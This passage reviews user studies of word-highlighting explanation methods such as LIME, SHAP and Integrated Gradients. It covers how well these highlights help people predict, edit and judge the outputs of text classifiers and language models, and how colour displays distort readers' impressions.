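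In one example, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had given tiny scores, below 0.04, to all three replaced words, so even a careful student who trusted the scores would have expected the label to stay the same. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME missed words the output depended on. But the new word "devoid" may have reversed the label by itself, and scores for the original sentence couldn't have shown that.

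A later experiment used a task in which people have little idea which words should matter. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, asked 36 people to predict the decisions of classifiers that detect machine-written text, both before and after seeing explanations of other decisions. SHAP helped them most, while LIME made their predictions worse.

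Schoenegger and colleagues chose pairs of documents with similar explanations, so that people could apply what they learned from one to the other. This made the task manageable, but SHAP might help less with documents chosen at random. Any improvement could also come partly from people becoming more familiar with the detectors.

### Editing text to change the output

People may learn which words matter to a model but still be unable to predict its output, because prediction requires weighing all the words together. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore gave 173 people a second task after they guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. Participants had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change the reviewer's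 opinion of the hotel.

Participants saw the classifier's new output after each edit. They worked on 20 training reviews, in which most groups also saw highlights, and 10 test reviews without highlights. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

| Shown with the training reviews | Correct guesses | Labels reversed in training | Labels reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
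| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights from an imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

The imitation was a simple linear model trained to reproduce BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The list contained the 20 words this model associated most strongly with each label.

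No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated Gradients helped people edit the reviews in front of them, but the benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed. Its scores evidently contained usable information about each review, but people didn't learn anything from them that they could apply to other reviews. LIME didn't help even while people could see its highlights. Participants did pay attention to them, since 49% of the words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words. But those edits contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence than edits guided by Integrated Gradients, so LIME's scores were probably at least part of the problem.

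The list of words had the clearest lasting benefit. It described how the imitation treated words across thousands of reviews, while LIME and Integrated Gradients each explained one review at a time. The imitation's weights without the list also seemed to help in the test, but the estimated gain of 7.3 percentage points has a confidence interval from −0.8 to 15.4.

Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier, which adds up a separate contribution from each word. The highlights came from the classifier's own weights, so there was little doubt that they were faithful. The highlights raised the share of labels people reversed in training from 8.2% to 36.7%, but people guessed the classifier's output correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% without highlights. Better scores alone would not have solved this problem, because people either couldn't work out the total from the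 coloured words or couldn't remember enough of the weights when they read a new review.

### Noticing errors

Neither Hase and Bansal nor Arora and colleagues measured whether people notice when a model's output is wrong, which is different from predicting the output. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment with models that estimated house prices, in which people could not correct the mistakes of any model they saw. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, highlights did not lead people to reject the faulty image models.

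A convincing explanation also doesn't mean that the output is correct. Hase and Bansal's students rated explanations of the film-review classifier's predictions on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.44 when the prediction was right and 4.12 when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students were told to judge how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, so the ratings don't show that they missed the errors. But the ratings do suggest that someone who doesn't know the right answer would get little warning of an error from how good the explanation looks.

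Even a perfectly faithful highlight covers only part of what a reader needs to check in generated text. If a summary gets a date wrong, the highlights may correctly point to the source sentence that contains the date, but the reader still has to compare that sentence with the summary to find the error.

### How highlights mislead

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people correctly read coloured highlights, in which a darker word has a higher score. They showed people highlighted sentences and asked how important one word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main study, 50 people each rated words in 150 sentences from English reviews. In a second study, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences presented as a fact-checking task.

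In both studies the researchers assigned the colours at random. A long word was therefore no more likely than a short one to have a high score, and the faithfulness of the scores didn't come into it. In a third study, 60 people saw scores from Integrated Gradients. The table shows which features affected the ratings after Schuff and colleagues accounted for the colour of the word:

| Feature | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
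|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative tone of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |

Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people were mostly reading the scores as intended. But in the English reviews, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be due to the larger coloured area behind longer words. Ratings also rose during the session, perhaps because people gave lower ratings at first in case stronger colours came later.

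The effect of tone suggests that people mixed their own judgment with what the colours showed. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important. Such doubt can be reasonable if a reader distrusts the scores, but a faithful score for an odd word could also expose a shortcut the model is using. A word's length gives readers no similar reason to trust its score more.

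Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colours of nearby words also affect how people interpret a word's score. They used sentences from Wikipedia, showing random scores to 64 people and SHAP scores to another 36, and again found that word length had an effect.

With random scores, people's rating of a word moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. A darkly shaded "New" could make "York" seem more important. When neighbouring words did not belong together, the rating moved the other way, so a word looked less important beside a darker one. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right and could go in either direction. Jacovi and colleagues suspect the results differed because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related. The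 exact pattern is therefore uncertain, although neighbouring words affected ratings in both experiments.

### Correcting the display

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the study with Integrated Gradients, in which each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlights and 50 with each correction. The first correction used a statistical model to estimate how much people would overrate or underrate each word, then made the word's colour lighter or darker to compensate. This reduced the drift in ratings over the session.

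The second correction replaced the highlights with bar charts, which removed the effect of word length. A bar shows a score by its height, so a long word no longer gets a larger block of colour. Neither correction removed every distortion. The study measured only how important people thought the words were, not whether the corrected displays helped them predict the model's output.

Jacovi and colleagues questioned whether displays should score individual words at all, but did not test a correction for neighbouring words. Scoring whole phrases would prevent colour differences within a phrase, but it would hide which word had the influence, and neighbouring phrases might still affect each other's ratings.

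### Explanations that people prefer

People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how much the explanations help. Hase and Bansal asked students whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating on film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, although it had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the students' predictions. Students were not clearly more likely to predict correctly with explanations they rated higher. The participants who judged the detectors of machine-written text also found LIME the most useful, although it made their predictions worse. SHAP did better than LIME on the tests of faithfulness, which included removing high-scoring tokens. SHAP and LIME explanations look much alike, so the display is unlikely to explain the preference.

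Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked people for opinions when they evaluated MExGen, a method that scores sentences before the phrases or words within them. They surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each saw news articles, machine-written summaries and pairs of highlighted explanations, and chose the one in each pair that seemed better at showing how the model had produced the summary.

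In deletion tests on the same model and type of article, C-LIME and L-SHAP each scored 14.7, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that gives groups of neighbouring tokens the same score, scored 10.7. The practitioners nevertheless preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP (p = 0.007) and thought it more faithful (p = 0.011), and showed no clear preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP. They also tended to think PartitionSHAP more faithful than L-SHAP (p = 0.046), although not significantly so after a correction for three comparisons. The user study therefore agrees only in part with these deletion tests, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that it broadly agreed with their automated tests.

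The practitioners also compared explanations based on the log-probability of the original summary with ones based on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. With C-LIME, 54.5% thought the BERTScore version was more faithful and 35.2% chose the log-probability version. The log-probability version had done well in deletion tests on every measure the researchers used, and they recommend it when probabilities are available.

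The practitioners could not alter the article and see what the model would write, so they could judge only whether the highlighted passages looked like a plausible source for the summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perceptions, but they also take it to imply that in some cases nothing may be lost by having access only to a model's text. The preference for similarity scores only weakly supports that conclusion.

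### Grouped words and written explanations

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets people choose which words to score together. Ten people used the tool to explain a language model's answers, and four machine-learning experts compared their explanations with automatic ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. When choosing the explanation that best informed them about the model's reasoning and whether its answer was correct, the experts picked the human-grouped version 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The exact percentages mean little because there were only four judges.

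The four novices among the ten users rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for the six users with machine-learning experience. But the novices rated it higher for helping them understand the model, at 6.3 compared with 5.8. Boyle and colleagues did not test how much either group had understood about the model.

Letting people regroup words also creates a risk that they will stop when the explanation looks right. In a worked example, GPT-4o mini correctly advised against a restaurant whose only dish was steak tartare, because the customer disliked raw meat. A developer found the sentence scores too vague and separated out phrases such as "only dish". These phrases then scored highly, and the explanation's result on a deletion-style test rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The developer concluded that the model had followed the correct reasoning. The better result supports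 the claim that the answer depended on those phrases, but a model could depend on them without combining the facts as the developer imagined.

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tried to make scores easier to read by adding explanations in ordinary language. Their web application, ELIA, shows how the words of a prompt influenced each word produced by OLMo-2, a generative model with seven billion parameters. ELIA displays the scores in a coloured grid, and a second AI model describes the grid. Other pages show parts of OLMo-2's internal workings.

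Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour. They found the grid of scores confusing and gave it a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. Even so, average scores on the comprehension questions ranged from 95% for novices to 100% for the most experienced group. Eidt and Feldhus take this as evidence that the written explanations helped novices catch up. But they report no comparison group that used ELIA without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy.

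The written explanations can also introduce the kind of misreading they are meant to prevent. In one example, a full stop had a high score for the word "It", which began the next sentence. According to the explanation, this showed that OLMo-2 had "recognized the need to start a new sentence". ELIA's automatic checker marked this claim as verified because the scores of both tokens were above a set threshold, which does not show that OLMo-2 recognized anything. Across three attribution methods, 181 of 204 claims about the scores passed such checks.
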